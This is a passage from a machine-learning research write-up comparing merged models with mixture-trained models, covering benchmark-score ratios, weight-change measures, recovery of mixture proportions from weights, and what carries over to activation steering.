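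Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, show that merged models can rank data mixtures much as trained models do without matching their scores. They trained 96 reference models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures, each for 50 billion tokens, and compared them with merges of seven component models. With components trained for 30 billion tokens, the merged and reference models' rankings in mathematics correlated at 0.98. But the merged models reached 68% of the reference models' scores in mathematics, 81% in code and 100% on general benchmarks.

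A smaller experiment in the same study varied the length of training, using one mathematics dataset and one code dataset in four proportions. After 2 billion tokens, the merged models' scores averaged 1.04 times those of the mixture-trained models in mathematics and 0.97 times in code. After 50 billion tokens, these ratios had fallen to 0.79 and 0.75. The study's measure of weight change rose from 3.1% to 10.5% over the same range. The Taylor expansion predicts a decline, though the experiment doesn't separate curvature from other effects of longer training.

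The individual scores after 50 billion tokens are more revealing than the averages:

| Share of code in the mixture | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code score, merged | 14.3 | 21.0 | 25.5 | 33.2 |
| Code score, trained on the mixture | 27.4 | 30.7 | 33.1 | 33.0 |
| Mathematics score, merged | 20.9 | 15.7 | 11.9 | 8.5 |
| Mathematics score, trained on the mixture | 22.1 | 19.7 | 17.4 | 11.8 |

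The merged and trained models are equally good at code when code has an 80% share, but at 20% the merged model scores only about half as high as the trained one. This gap on the minority task appeared with longer training, since the scores at 20% were still close (15.9 and 16.8) after 2 billion tokens.

A likely reason is that learning has diminishing returns. Training on a fifth of a very large dataset still gives most of the benefit of training on all of it, while merging at 20% cuts the code offset to a fifth of its length. Prompts may behave similarly, since 12 demonstrations out of 60 are enough to make a task clear. The merged model's steeper response to the share also resembles the S-curve that averaged logits produce, but benchmark scores are not probabilities, and this could be a coincidence.

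There is separate evidence that a model's weights reflect the proportions of its training mixture. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2, two small, old language models, on 40 known mixtures per dataset, then estimated each mixture from the original and final weights and a small labelled sample. The average error per share was as low as 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, compared with 0.154 for always guessing equal shares. This is a narrow test because the "domains" were classes within a dataset, such as news topics. The result parallels the location claim for hidden states, since recovering λ from the weights doesn't imply that a weighted average of offsets would produce the same model.

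All the comparisons of merged and mixture-trained models use benchmark scores, and in most of the inputs the task is clear, as in a request for a Python function. The scores therefore show how well one model retains several skills, but not how it would divide its probability among several correct answers to a single input.

### What carries over to activations

The logit algebra is the same for offsets and task vectors, so averaging either can exaggerate the majority task. The small-step condition carries over only in part. With offsets, it limits how far fine-tuning has moved the weights, while with patched states the distance that matters is between v_A and v_B. For closely related tasks, that distance should be smaller and the response closer to linear.

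Zhu's measurements inside merged models show that even a small non-additive part of the hidden states can affect the output distribution, so high similarity between hidden states is not a reliable guide to the output. The merged states were close to linear combinations of the separate models' states, with cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.98, but removing the non-additive part at one layer still cut the measured interaction in the output by about 19%. However, when merging had badly damaged a model, removing this part repaired none of the damage, so finding it in a failed merge doesn't show that it caused the failure.

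Zhu also found that 75–90% of the non-additivity that single layers seemed to generate was rounding error from the 16-bit number format the models normally run in. The same error could distort measurements of how far a mixed prompt's hidden state lies from the segment between two task vectors. That displacement is also a small difference between large vectors, so it should be calculated in 32-bit precision.

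The two interventions differ most in how much of the model's processing they change. An offset changes the weights in many or all layers, so it affects how the model processes every token, including those in the query and the answer. An injected vector changes one layer's state at one position and affects later tokens only when they attend to that position. Success with merged weights is therefore weak evidence that one injected vector could achieve the same result.

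A merged model and a mixture-trained model can both answer a bare query, so the difference between them comes entirely from their weights. The results on offsets can therefore help predict the gap between conditions (b) and (c) of the three-way comparison, where both runs use a bare query, but not the gap between (a) and (b).
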